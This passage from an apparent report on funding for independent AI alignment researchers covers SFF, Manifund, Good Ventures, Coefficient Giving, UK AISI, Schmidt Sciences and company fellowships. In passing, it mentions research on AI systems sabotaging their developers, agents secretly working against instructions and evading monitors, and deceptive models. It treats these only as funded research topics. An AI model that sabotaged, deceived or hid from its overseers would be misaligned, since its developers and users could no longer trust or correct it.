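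Lorell's $230,000 combined $80,000 from the main panel, $110,000 from the Freedom Track and $40,000 from the simulated recommender. Excluding the speculation grant, the round added $100,000. Like an LTFF stipend, neither figure is equivalent to a salary, and a sponsor may also charge a fee.

A researcher therefore needs a willing charity as well as a convincing proposal. Wentworth also used Lightcone, Payor used the Good Forever Foundation, and many small projects use Ashgro, which specialises in fiscal sponsorship. Someone who already knows people at one of these organisations can probably arrange sponsorship quickly, but a newcomer in another country may find it harder. A researcher can instead set up a company. SFF accepts applications from companies, mainly in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, if they are already incorporated and have a bank account.

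### Matching pledges

In 2025 SFF began making some of its recommendations as matching pledges, which the funder pays only if the applicant raises money from other donors. The applicant chooses a deadline and a matching rate between 0.25 and 4. At a rate of 2, the funder pays $2 for every $1 of outside donations, so the applicant has to raise $50,000 to collect a full pledge of $100,000.

Applicants had a reason to accept the risk, because opting for a pledge raised their evaluation. The software counted the good that outside donations would do as well as the good done by Tallinn's money. A low rate brings in more outside money for each of his dollars but makes the pledge harder to collect. The Centre for the Governance of AI chose 0.25 for a pledge of $696,000, so it needed almost $2.8 million from others. The Flourishing Future Foundation chose 3 for a pledge of $270,000, so it needed $90,000.

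Matching pledges made up $9.7 million of the $34.33 million that SFF recommended in 2025, and some of the pledged money may never be paid.

None of the 29 pledges in the 2025 announcement went to a named researcher. The closest was a $100,000 pledge shared by the AI Standards Lab and Holtman Systems Research. A pledge suits an organisation that already has regular donors and expects to raise the money anyway. A researcher deciding whether to leave a job would have to find a second funder before the first one paid anything, and few others funded individuals in these years. But a researcher who already has a promise from the LTFF or a private donor could use a small pledge at a high rate. At a rate of 4, for example, $15,000 from someone else would bring in $60,000.

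### The 2026 round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026. It set aside $14 million to $28 million of this for its main round, which covers AI, and the rest for three smaller rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement. In the autumn it announced that the main round had come to $63.64 million.

Most of the increase came from a second donor, Dustin Moskovitz, whom SFF lists beside Tallinn as a source for many of the 2026 grants. The entries add up to about $34 million from Tallinn (including $9 million in matching pledges) and $29 million from Moskovitz. Tallinn's total was about the same as in 2025. SFF planned to pay out the grants before the end of the year, so some may still have been only recommendations in early December.

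Little of the new money went to individuals. The table counts alignment research grants that SFF lists under a researcher's name and leaves out university groups. For 2023, it relies on the titles of the Lightspeed awards.

| Round | SFF's estimate | Expected total | Grants under a researcher's name | Their value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $9M–$21M | $21.29M | about 25 | $2.0M |
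| 2024 | $5M–$15M | $19.86M | 1 | $0.10M |
| 2025 | $10M–$20M | $34.92M | 4 | $1.28M |
| 2026, main round | $14M–$28M | $63.64M | 3 | $0.73M |

The three in 2026 were the Eisenstat programme ($500,000), Payor ($207,000) and Petr Salaba ($26,000). Moskovitz provided all but $100,000 of this money. Wentworth and Lorell are not on the list, though they may not have applied. The overall total nearly doubled in a year, while the amount for named researchers fell by more than 40%.

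Small teams did better. Dovetail, which works on the mathematical theory of agents, was due to receive just over $1 million, nearly all from Moskovitz. Simplex, another small research group, was due $647,000. Some recipients also support people who have no employer. The Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research, which gives researchers and students a place to live while they work, was due $646,000 and a matching pledge of $239,000. Independent researchers therefore gained more from SFF than the table shows, but to benefit this way they first had to join a group or win a place on someone else's programme.

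The rise may also be fragile. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) suspected that the wealth of both Tallinn and Moskovitz was heavily exposed to AI. If so, a crash in the value of AI companies would shrink both donors' giving at once, and having two donors would protect grantees less than it seems to.

### Manifund's regrantors

Chen co-founded Manifund, a charity that started a regranting programme in 2023, the year after the Future Fund collapsed. The programme works much like the Future Fund's did, and its regrantors usually work in the field. No panel has to meet, so a regrantor who already knows an applicant's work can decide quickly.

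Manifund does much more of this in public than the Future Fund did. Researchers post their proposals and budgets on its website, where anyone can read them, ask questions or donate. Regrantors usually explain their grants there too. A researcher with no contacts can put a proposal where regrantors will see it, though it still helps if one of them knows the applicant. Because Manifund is a charity, it can receive a donation and pay the researcher, who does not need a separate fiscal sponsor.

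Tallinn's money has also supported Manifund. In 2024 SFF's main panel recommended $90,000 for it, including $60,000 that a speculator had already granted. That was less than Payor alone received in any round that funded him.

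## Good Ventures withdraws from some areas, 2024 and 2025

Even in its largest year, Tallinn's giving was much smaller than that of Good Ventures, the foundation behind Open Philanthropy. In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding some kinds of work, and people in effective altruism argued for months about what this meant. The foundation's spending on AI safety then rose steeply. Independent researchers probably lost less from the announced withdrawals than from Open Philanthropy's less publicized decisions about which topics to list and which grants were worth its staff's time.

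### The announcement

Good Ventures wrote that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes" that made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It would not drop a whole programme, and it generally planned to keep increasing its funding for the fields it already supported. By default, it would not enter new causes in the near term. It had already told the grantees directly affected, and it stressed that Good Ventures, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision.

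Alexander Berger, who ran Open Philanthropy, apologised to those grantees in a forum post. He also said his staff would apply a higher bar to grants that might use up the donors' limited attention. A project could therefore be rejected even if it looked like good value for money, because the donors would have to spend too much time understanding or defending it.

Neither statement gave a dollar figure for the exits, but later figures allow a rough upper limit. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, directed over $1 billion that year, more than 50% above the year before, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). That puts 2024 at about $650 million. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) reports that about 15% of the 2024 money came from other donors. The upper limit, five per cent of the rest, is about $28 million, which is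 a small sum for Good Ventures but roughly five times what the LTFF paid out in the eleven months to March 2024.

### Which areas lost funding

Good Ventures did not publish a list of the areas it was leaving with its statement, so commenters had to piece one together. Berger gave one example, research on whether digital minds could matter morally. This was not strictly an exit, because his staff had only wanted to explore the area and Good Ventures did not plan to fund it. A later forum post about the finances of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, confirmed that Good Ventures had left two areas, farmed invertebrates and wild animals. Good Ventures' money had supported much of the organisation's work over the previous 18 months.

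Other reports are less well supported. One commenter added gene editing to the list but did not know what kind. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone and has managed LTFF grants, described the new policy as closer to a blacklist than a change of priorities. He believed it covered the rationalist community around LessWrong, and said Open Philanthropy had become very reluctant to fund anything right of centre in American politics.

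One person flatly denied that last claim without giving evidence. Others pointed to older grants, such as one in 2021 to a criminal justice project at the American Conservative Union, but grants from before June 2024 cannot show what Good Ventures would accept afterwards. Better evidence came on 1 October 2025, when Berger announced that the foundation had partly changed its position. It was now open to work on digital minds and would consider, case by case, a wider range of proposals in right-of-centre AI policy and a few smaller areas, including research on humanity's long-run future. Habryka had therefore been at least partly right about the politics.

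| Area | Evidence that Good Ventures had stopped or refused funding | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital minds | Berger's post | Open again |
| Farmed invertebrates and wild animals | Post about Rethink Priorities' finances | Not mentioned |
| Right-of-centre AI policy | Habryka's account, and the later reversal | Wider range, case by case |
| Research on the long-run future | The later reversal | Wider range, case by case |
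| Gene editing | One commenter | Not mentioned |
| Rationalist organisations | Habryka's account | Not mentioned |

Berger did not think the reversal was a huge change in practice, because Open Philanthropy could by then take many such proposals to other donors.

### What this meant for alignment researchers

Technical alignment research is not on the list. The closest listed area is digital minds. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety laboratory Redwood Research, argued that developers might one day pay AI systems to reveal their own misalignment, and that this would require finding out what such systems want, if they want anything. Wei Dai doubted it would work. He wrote that an AI system would suspect a trick, and that developers could fake an honest offer much more easily than they could make one the system had reason to believe. Anyone who wanted funding to work on this question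 in 2024 had to seek it from someone other than the field's largest funder.

Independent researchers may have lost more grants through Lightcone than through any of the exits known to have followed from the June statement. Lightcone's Lightspeed programme funded far more named alignment researchers in 2023 than SFF did in any later round. Habryka said he had largely stopped working on Lightspeed because Open Philanthropy cut its funding for everything Lightcone did apart from LessWrong. The comparison depends on his account, and he had an obvious interest in the matter. Tallinn or another donor could have paid Lightcone's running costs instead.

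### Attention, conviction and reputation

Good Ventures said that working in so many areas had "stretched us too thin" and that it wanted to concentrate on strategies its leaders had time for and felt "more bought in" to. One commenter could not see why research on digital minds would take more of the donors' attention than technical AI safety. Habryka guessed that "limited capacity" was a euphemism, and that Moskovitz and Tuna either did not think the work was valuable or worried about its effect on their public reputation.

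The reply came from someone writing as one of the donors, whose forum account now appears as anonymous. This person considered all the areas valuable in expectation, but feared that work on digital minds would lead the public to think AI safety was about conscious machines turning on people, which could damage the whole movement. The commenter later took back this partial agreement with Habryka because readers had treated it as only a concern about public relations.

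Another participant quoted several remarks that they attributed to Moskovitz. In them, he wrote that energy, attention, stress and political influence were "more finite than capital". He said he could not know everyone in the community and had disagreed with the results too often "to trust by default". He also declined to discuss particular decisions because any detail would give critics more to attack, which is probably why nobody published a list.

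The three explanations are more compatible than they seemed in the argument. Defending a grant is more draining for a donor who was never sure of it, and the anonymous donor gave insect welfare as an example. After long thought, the donor was still not convinced that it was better than helping chickens, cows or pigs, and preferred to leave it to a funder who felt strongly about it.

Someone then suggested that Good Ventures give a lump sum to an independent grantmaker and leave the choices and the blame to others. The anonymous donor had once proposed this, and colleagues had called it naive. In 2019 the donors had made a grant to a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's controversial district attorney, and people in the city still blamed them for him. Regranting is one of the easiest ways to fund a lone researcher with an odd idea, but a donor who expects to be blamed for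 every grant the grantmaker goes on to make has good reason to avoid it.

### Relying on one funder

Berger called the heavy reliance on Good Ventures a structural risk, especially in work on global catastrophes such as those AI might cause. Habryka complained that Open Philanthropy had helped create that risk. He had spent years on projects, above all SFF and Lightspeed, meant to bring in more funders. He said Open Philanthropy had declined to fund these projects and repeatedly discouraged him from working on them.

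One commenter found this puzzling because Tallinn already wanted to give through both programmes, so money from Open Philanthropy would only have turned them into regranting schemes for the same big donor. Habryka answered that he had asked for development and running costs, not for money to give away. Lightspeed was supposed to let donors other than Tallinn join in. He conceded that it was "not a crazy decision" to leave the costs to Tallinn, and thought the discouragement had done more harm than the refusal.

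Moskovitz did not dispute the charge and accepted "a good deal of responsibility". He was sorry to hear that Open Philanthropy might have dissuaded Habryka, and he regretted the lost time. He wrote that when FTX appeared, it had felt as though the field was finally getting several large donors. Another participant thought senior people in effective altruism shared the blame, because they had talked others out of taking well-paid jobs to earn money for donations.

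Berger hoped to bring other donors to Open Philanthropy. Habryka doubted that this would give the field independent sources of money, because staff would still consider Moskovitz's reputation when they advised other donors. He thought some staff should leave and set up a separate organisation if a donor with more than about $200 million appeared. The anonymous donor replied that the foundation's power came from the lack of alternatives, not from formal control, and offered to leave Open Philanthropy's board.

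Organisations that depended on Good Ventures could not easily look for other donors. One commenter pointed out that charities usually receive roughly what a project costs and have nothing left for fundraising, while sales and marketing may make up 20–60% of a growing business's costs. An independent researcher on a stipend is even worse off, because writing applications takes time away from research.

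The field became somewhat less dependent on one source. Coefficient Giving directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, about a fifth of its total. *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) roughly estimates Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants that year at $400 million, nearly three-quarters of the total for all the funders listed. For 2026 it estimates $1 billion for Coefficient Giving and just under $800 million for the rest, which would reduce Coefficient Giving's share to a little over half. Some of that money is counted twice, and most of the 2026 amounts were still plans when the bulletin came out. The bulletin also lists Moskovitz among the first funders of Lightcone Commons, which Habryka announced in 2026.

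### The 2025 list of topics

Open Philanthropy narrowed its funding in a different way when it chose which research to invite. Early in 2025 it called for applications in technical AI safety and expected to spend about $40 million in five months, or more if it received enough good proposals. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) covers 21 research areas and marks some of them as favourites and others as long shots:

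| Open Philanthropy's attitude | Areas | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Especially eager | 8 | Testing whether safeguards would stop an AI system that tried to sabotage its developers; estimating the chance of very rare misbehaviour |
| No special mark | 10 | Erasing dangerous knowledge from a model; explaining in theory why neural networks generalise well or badly |
| High bar | 3 | Conceptual work on AI risk, including the nature of agency; entirely new plans for aligning superintelligence; more transparent model designs |

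Projects had to study large language models or produce insights that could plausibly apply to them. Open Philanthropy gave priority to proposals within the 21 areas but expected to fund a few outside them. It said the list leaned towards topics its evaluators knew and was not an objective ranking.

Theory was therefore eligible, and one of the eight favoured areas was meant for people with strong theoretical backgrounds. Agent foundations, the study of what an agent is and which goals it would keep as it became more capable, was also eligible but had to meet the high bar. Open Philanthropy's detailed guide, *TAIS RFP* (2025), explained that such work had long had "an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability", and that the staff might not be able to tell useful proposals from irrelevant ones. The guide in effect advised applicants to choose another topic if they could.

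The second reason is more about the funder than the research. At the LTFF, Habryka had the same trouble with Vanessa Kosoy's mathematics but recommended her grant anyway. The guide links to Kosoy's description of her research programme as an example of conceptual work, and to a critique by John Wentworth. Open Philanthropy's staff evidently knew of both researchers, yet both worked in the area where it warned applicants to expect a high bar.

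Newcomers to that area had even less chance of funding. Open Philanthropy wanted applicants studying agency to have a strong record of progress on philosophically difficult questions, and it preferred projects that could connect with experiments. It would pay for three or six months of planning for new approaches to superintelligence, but again only for people with a record in a difficult field. For the call as a whole, though, it encouraged applications from people who had "barely thought about" the topics.

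### Applying for a technical safety grant

Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, and Open Philanthropy aimed to answer within two weeks. It invited promising applicants to send a full proposal, preferably within six weeks, and hoped to decide about two months after receiving it. Someone who took the full six weeks might wait almost four months from their expression of interest to a decision, compared with about a month at the LTFF. Payment came later, after legal checks.

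An individual could request funding for a salary, collaborators and research costs for a project lasting six months to two years. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million. The LTFF's average grant was about $38,000, so many of the projects it supported would have been unusually small for this call. Open Philanthropy also offered quick funding for computing and access to AI models, which could suit a researcher whose living expenses were already covered.

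Applications closed on 15 April 2025. Open Philanthropy accepted late expressions of interest until 15 July, but judged them more strictly. A researcher whose LTFF grant ended that autumn could no longer submit a new idea to the same call, though Open Philanthropy still had other programmes.

### Grants for changing career

The programme closest to a small personal grant was Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding*. It accepts applications all year from people in any country. Applicants submit a 250-word proposal, a 250-word personal statement, a short budget, a CV and transcripts, and staff try to reply within six weeks. Individuals can request money for graduate study, unpaid internships, independent study or time to explore a new career. One example on the programme's page is a recent physics PhD who wants six months to study machine learning and try some interpretability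 projects.

That example resembles many LTFF grants, but this programme's purpose is to help people into careers that could reduce catastrophic risks, and applicants have to explain how the money will do that. Bryce Cai received three to six months of support to move into technical AI safety. He planned a series of introductory projects but dropped the plan when the biosecurity organisation SecureBio offered him an internship, and he then took a full-time job there. Robi Rahman used four months of part-time support for study and internships, and later worked as a data scientist at the research institute Epoch AI. Given the programme's purpose, both grants were successes. A researcher who wants to stay independent has a harder case to make, although the rules do not exclude people already working in the field.

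Recipients must also report any other income they receive during the grant, and Coefficient Giving may change the grant's amount or length in response. It may also turn down promising applicants who can get equivalent funding elsewhere. These rules make it difficult for independent researchers to combine several small grants, which gives them some protection against losing any one grant.

Two other calls were open to individuals but were mainly for work other than alignment research. Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* supports courses, mentoring, events, blogs and podcasts, and is not primarily for direct research. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, due 25 January 2026, did invite research, but on policy and governance. An alignment researcher could apply to the first to run a reading group or to the second to write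 about regulation.

### Regranting through FAR.AI

Despite the donors' worries about regranting, Open Philanthropy gave $12 million to FAR.AI, a non-profit AI safety research organisation, to pass on to others. FAR.AI describes the programme in *Grantmaking* as support for "academics and independent researchers". It had too few people to evaluate open applications, so it considered only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record. It planned to invite public proposals later.

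FAR.AI names four recipients, at UC Berkeley, UC Santa Barbara, the University of Maryland and ETH Zurich, but does not say how much each received. The $12 million is therefore the amount Open Philanthropy provided, not the amount researchers received. The programme also does not show that regranting alone brings money to people without an employer. Experts asked for nominations will tend to think of people they know, most of whom work at institutions.

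FAR.AI also announced commitments from Coefficient Giving, SFF and others for its own research and for building the field in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). That money is separate from the regranting budget.

Berger was not keen to do much more regranting. In his 2026 letter he wrote that it could be very effective in particular cases, but that moving grantmakers from Coefficient Giving's payroll to a grantee's did not necessarily improve efficiency much. This is a fair point about a $5 million grant but less convincing for a $40,000 one, where a regrantor's main advantage is that they may already know the applicant's work.

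### More money in larger grants

Berger wrote in March 2025 that Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field, had committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety research in 2024 and that this had been too slow, so "narrowing" describes the budget poorly. He blamed trouble hiring senior staff and disappointment with earlier grants, which had kept Open Philanthropy from noticing how much more useful such research was becoming as AI systems improved. About $25 million, apparently half of the year's total, had gone to projects that measured what AI agents could do. During the same period, the LTFF was still rejecting people it would have funded before FTX collapsed.

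The figures below are commitments, not money already paid. They come from Coefficient Giving's 2026 letter and its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The letter's 2024 figure is slightly lower than Berger's earlier one. The second row of the table covers a broader category, so it isn't directly comparable with the first.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety | $46M | $157M | no separate figure |
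| Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168M | $351M | over $1 billion expected |

The $157 million went to more than 200 grants, averaging a little under $785,000 each, about twenty times the LTFF's average. The largest grants became much larger in 2026, when Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That is about nine times everything the LTFF paid out between January 2022 and March 2024. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three for Epoch AI. Berger told Smith, in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that organisations like Redwood would clearly not exist without philanthropy. These organisations also hire alignment researchers, including some who might otherwise have needed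 their own grants.

Staff time had become scarcer than money. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, in May 2026, that a new colleague would probably move more than $30 million in their first year. Without that hire, the money would usually sit in an account for another year. Distributing $30 million in grants of $40,000 would require 750 grants, or about fifteen a week, which is more than one person could get through even if they thought every grant was excellent.

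A commenter who had sometimes evaluated applications for SFF was not persuaded. SFF's temporary recommenders moved millions of dollars after a month or two of work, and the commenter could name five organisations that could each use another $10 million. The grantmaker replied that such organisations might be waiting for a renewal, might want money from someone other than Coefficient Giving, or might make good use of the extra money but still not meet Coefficient Giving's bar. The team also wanted to do work that SFF mostly didn't, such as identifying a gap in the field, designing an organisation to fill it and recruiting a founder.

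The team had closed one of its calls for proposals to make time for this. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Coefficient Giving said that funders received no promising applications for most of the work it wanted done. Coefficient Giving also began winding down its Forecasting Fund in February 2026, according to its *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting.

The change suits people who are ready to start an organisation, but it does little for someone who wants to work alone on a problem of their own choosing, unless a grantmaker wants the same problem solved. Unsolicited applications did not stop altogether. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, which describes a placement with the technical safety team, still lists processing incoming proposals and helping to write a future call as part of the work.

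## Programmes run by governments, foundations and AI companies, 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2026, the British government, several foundations and the leading AI companies also began paying outsiders to do alignment research, or paid more of them than before. Many of their programmes were formally open to individuals, but almost all the recipients of the large research grants worked at an institution. People with no employer did better with the AI companies' fellowships, which offered a few months of supervised work.

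### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organisation within the British government, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with a little over £15 million, or about $20 million. That was a lot for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put Open Philanthropy's funding for technical alignment and oversight at about $12 million in the previous year. (This is a narrower category than the roughly $50 million Berger gave for all technical safety research.)

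Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and the foundation Schmidt Sciences were among the first partners. OpenAI, Microsoft and others had joined by February 2026, and UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* gave the new total as £27 million. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of this, about a fifth.

Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, usually for 6 to 24 months. The minimum, about $67,000, was well above the LTFF's average grant of $38,000. UK AISI wanted research on preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, and on designing systems that don't attempt them. It had no preference between theory and experiment, and OpenAI listed complexity theory, game theory and cryptography among the subjects. Mathematical researchers therefore had more reason to apply to this programme than to Open Philanthropy's 2025 call, which set a high bar for much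 conceptual work.

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* describes a two-stage selection process. Applicants first wrote up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on what they would deliver and 200 on the budget, and listed their five most relevant earlier works. UK AISI judged these applications on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the team's ability to deliver. Shortlisted applicants then had about four weeks to improve their proposals with a research sponsor from UK AISI. The sponsor did not sit on the panel that assessed the final version.

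| Stage | Number | Share of all applications | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | over 800 | n/a | n/a |
| Shortlisted | 101 | under 13% | under 13% |
| Funded | 60 | at most 7.5% | 59% |

The Alignment Project was much harder to get into than the LTFF, which accepted 19.3% of applications in the eleven months to March 2024, when it was short of money. UK AISI eliminated most applicants at the first stage, for which it had allowed only a week. The money that arrived later probably helped those who reached the second stage, because at the average award of about £450,000, the original £15 million would have paid for 33 projects instead of 60.

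UK AISI's announcement describes three of the winners. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems in check, including what happens when designers deliberately make a system forget things. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose outcomes follow a known probability distribution, which might make AI systems easier to predict and steer.

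Bengio also sits on the project's advisory board, which advises on research direction. UK AISI had told its reviewers to consider conflicts of interest from the first stage.

The £27 million has been awarded, but researchers receive it slowly. UK AISI pays monthly in arrears after recipients report on their milestones, so researchers on a two-year project that began in early 2026 will still be receiving payments in 2028.

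### Applying to UK AISI without an institution

Applicants to UK AISI's Alignment Project had to confirm, before starting an application, that they were applying on behalf of an academic institution, a non-profit or a company, and enter its legal registration number. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) defines affiliation as an employment contract with the host organisation for the full length of the grant. Under this rule, a doctoral student could not lead a project unless the university employed them.

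UK AISI then held a webinar on 11 August 2025 and added its answers to the same document two days later, four weeks before applications closed. The answers were much more welcoming to small teams and independent researchers. Teams of one or two could apply, UK AISI had no preference for larger teams, and independent researchers would "usually be paired with a sponsoring organisation" that would receive and manage the money. But UK AISI left the employment rule in place. A sponsor could meet this rule by hiring the researcher for the length of the project, but UK AISI described the sponsor's role only as administering the money. It also didn't explain what someone still waiting for a sponsor should enter as a registration number.

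A person with no institution could therefore apply, with some awkwardness, but it is less clear whether UK AISI funded anyone in that position. It counted the applications as coming from 466 institutions, and the leaders of the three projects it described all have an institution. Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta, reported that four Canadian researchers received funding, and two of them, Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang, also have institutions. The 60 projects came from 8 countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, and the applicants came from 42.

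The one other way for independent researchers to take part was as collaborators, who could be individual consultants not employed by the host. The host received the grant, paid them and took responsibility for their work. Someone who knew a professor with a suitable project could earn an income this way, though probably not by pursuing their own research agenda.

Other rules made the programme a poor substitute for the LTFF. The grants did not cover training, whereas the LTFF had often paid people to learn. UK AISI also warned people changing careers that it was less likely to approve their applications without evidence of earlier work in the field. It paid in arrears, so recipients had to cover the first month or two of costs themselves. A university can do that easily, but a researcher who has just left a job may not be able to. UK AISI would consider one advance payment in exceptional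 cases.

The grant also belonged to the host. If the lead researcher moved to another university, the funding agreement ended.

### The missing second round

When the British government announced the winners of *The Alignment Project*'s first round, it promised that a second would open in the summer of 2026. UK AISI now says on the project's website that applications are closed and that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely. It expects to run more *academic* grant programmes, but judging by that wording, they would offer little to people outside universities.

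Its earlier programmes had a similar slant. According to UK AISI's *Grants*, the Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, offered £50,000 to £200,000 to researchers based at academic institutions and non-profits. UK AISI also chose 20 projects for grants on "systemic" safety, meaning the effects of AI on systems such as hospitals, banks and power grids. Few alignment researchers, even those at universities, would have had a suitable project.

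Britain's other public funder in this area is the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which pays for ambitious projects that research councils might consider too risky. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme aims to give AI systems mathematical guarantees of safety. The teams in ARIA's *Funded projects* include specialists in category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, and in formal verification, which uses proofs to check that software behaves as intended. ARIA also runs a newer programme, Scaling Trust, on secure cooperation between AI agents, and was still advertising funding for it in autumn 2026.

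ARIA generally accepts applications from individuals as well as universities and companies, so a mathematician working alone would not need an affiliation to apply. But it describes the recipients of funding from its Safeguarded AI programme as research and development teams. The programme also has its own technical plan, and an independent researcher has to want to work on part of it.

### Schmidt Sciences

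Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, managed three relevant calls for proposals in 2026. It issued the third jointly with the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems can work well with each other and with people.

| Call | Main subject | Grant size | Length | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science of Trustworthy AI | Why AI systems learn the wrong goals, how to measure this, and how to oversee systems more capable than people | Up to $1M, or $1M to $5M and above | 1–3 years | 17 May |
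| AI interpretability | Finding and correcting deceptive behaviour by examining a model's inner workings | $300,000–$1M | 1–3 years | 26 May |
| Multi-agent safety | Risks from AI systems that interact | Up to $300,000, or $300,000–$1M | 1–2 years | 8 August |

The multi-agent call had a budget of $10 million, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*. The interpretability call was a pilot, and Schmidt Sciences said it might provide much more money if the pilot produced real progress. It wanted methods that worked in realistic situations as well as on academic tests.

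For the trustworthy AI call, staff and outside reviewers judged proposals on their fit with the research agenda, rigour, possible impact, cost and team. Schmidt Sciences also published a list of common reasons for failure, such as proposing a new benchmark without showing that it measured what the applicants claimed, or promising to "explore" a subject without describing any experiments.

Individual researchers could apply to the trustworthy AI call, and *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* opens the pilot to them too. But the trustworthy AI call invites individuals, teams and institutions "across universities, national laboratories, institutes, and nonprofit research organizations", which may well mean individuals who work at one of these. EPFL's *Schmidt Sciences*, a Swiss university's notice about a Schmidt call on modelling materials, uses almost the same words and adds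 that the recipient of the money must be a registered charity or its equivalent. If the foundation applied that rule to its AI safety calls, an unaffiliated researcher would have needed a fiscal sponsor, whose fee would probably have had to fit within the trustworthy AI call's 10% limit on indirect costs.

The more serious obstacle is that the foundation preferred collaborations among several lead researchers and laboratories, and was most interested in the larger grants. Someone who wanted $60,000 to work alone for a year was allowed to ask for it under the trustworthy AI call, but staff wanted projects costing up to a hundred times as much. Schmidt Sciences planned to notify applicants to that call of its decisions in the summer of 2026, and applicants to the multi-agent call in the autumn. It is not yet clear whether anyone without an institution succeeded.

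### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI created the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work together on safety. That October it set up the AI Safety Fund with more than $10 million from the four companies, Schmidt Sciences, Jaan Tallinn and two other foundations. The Forum announced that the money was for "independent researchers", by which it meant people who had employers other than the four companies and were affiliated with universities, research institutes and startups.

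The AI Safety Fund has made two rounds of grants. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from December 2025, lists 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals, who had received a total of more than $5 million. At most 11% of proposals were successful, and recipients received an average of at least $455,000 each. The grants came from calls for proposals issued about a year earlier on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents and synthetic content.

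All 11 recipients are organisations. Apollo Research is building monitors that use only AI agents' visible behaviour to catch those secretly working against their instructions. FAR.AI, which also regrants Open Philanthropy's money, is comparing how quickly attacks on language models and defences against them improve. The University of Toronto is studying how groups of AI agents might punish bad behaviour among themselves. Morgan State University, SecureBio and Nemesys Insights, a limited liability company, also received grants.

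An individual's chances of getting funded have probably worsened since then. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* reserves the remaining money for narrow projects on urgent problems.

### Foresight Institute's offices

Foresight Institute, a San Francisco non-profit that supports research on emerging technologies, accepts applications from individuals, and its grants are closer in size to the LTFF's. Its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* programme typically offered $30,000 to $100,000 to those who applied by 31 October 2026. Successful applicants could also get computing power and a desk at the institute's hub in San Francisco or Berlin.

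Foresight strongly favours people who will work at a hub regularly or come for intensive periods, and it considers requests for money alone only in exceptional cases. An independent researcher in Berlin would get an office and colleagues, which an LTFF stipend did not provide. Someone with children in another city would find the grant much harder to use.

Foresight also wanted projects to use AI as their main tool and to fall into one of three areas: computing that individuals or communities own, ways for people and AI systems to coordinate, and AI-driven biology, neuroscience and nanotechnology. The second area includes "decentralized alignment" and institutions that could assess and insure AI risk. These criteria probably excluded a researcher who wanted to spend a year on the theory of agency, though one planning automated experiments could qualify.

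Staff review applications first and send the strong ones to technical advisers. The process takes about three months after the deadline, so the institute is unlikely to have made grants from this call before late January 2027. Foresight Institute's earlier *Secure AI Grant*, which was also open to individuals, took applications all year, reviewed them every quarter and aimed to decide within eight weeks of each deadline.

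### From company grants to company fellowships

In December 2023 OpenAI introduced a grant programme similar to the LTFF's but larger. Its Superalignment Fast Grants provided $10 million, partly from Eric Schmidt, for research on aligning AI systems more capable than people. Academic laboratories, non-profits and individual researchers could apply for $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. OpenAI did not require experience in alignment and promised decisions within four weeks of the closing date.

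The grants came from OpenAI's Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Both left in May 2024, and the company broke up the team. OpenAI's $7.5 million for the Alignment Project is a similar amount, but applicants had to go through UK AISI to get it.

More recently, companies have paid individuals through fellowships. Anthropic announced its Fellows Program in late 2024, with 10 to 15 places in the first group. Fellows worked full time for six months with mentors from Anthropic and received $2,100 a week, plus about $10,000 a month for computing and other research costs. For 2026 the company raised the stipend to $3,850 a week, or about $16,700 a month, and shortened the fellowship to four months. The LTFF awarded John Wentworth, who was already an established researcher, $15,000 a month for three times as long.

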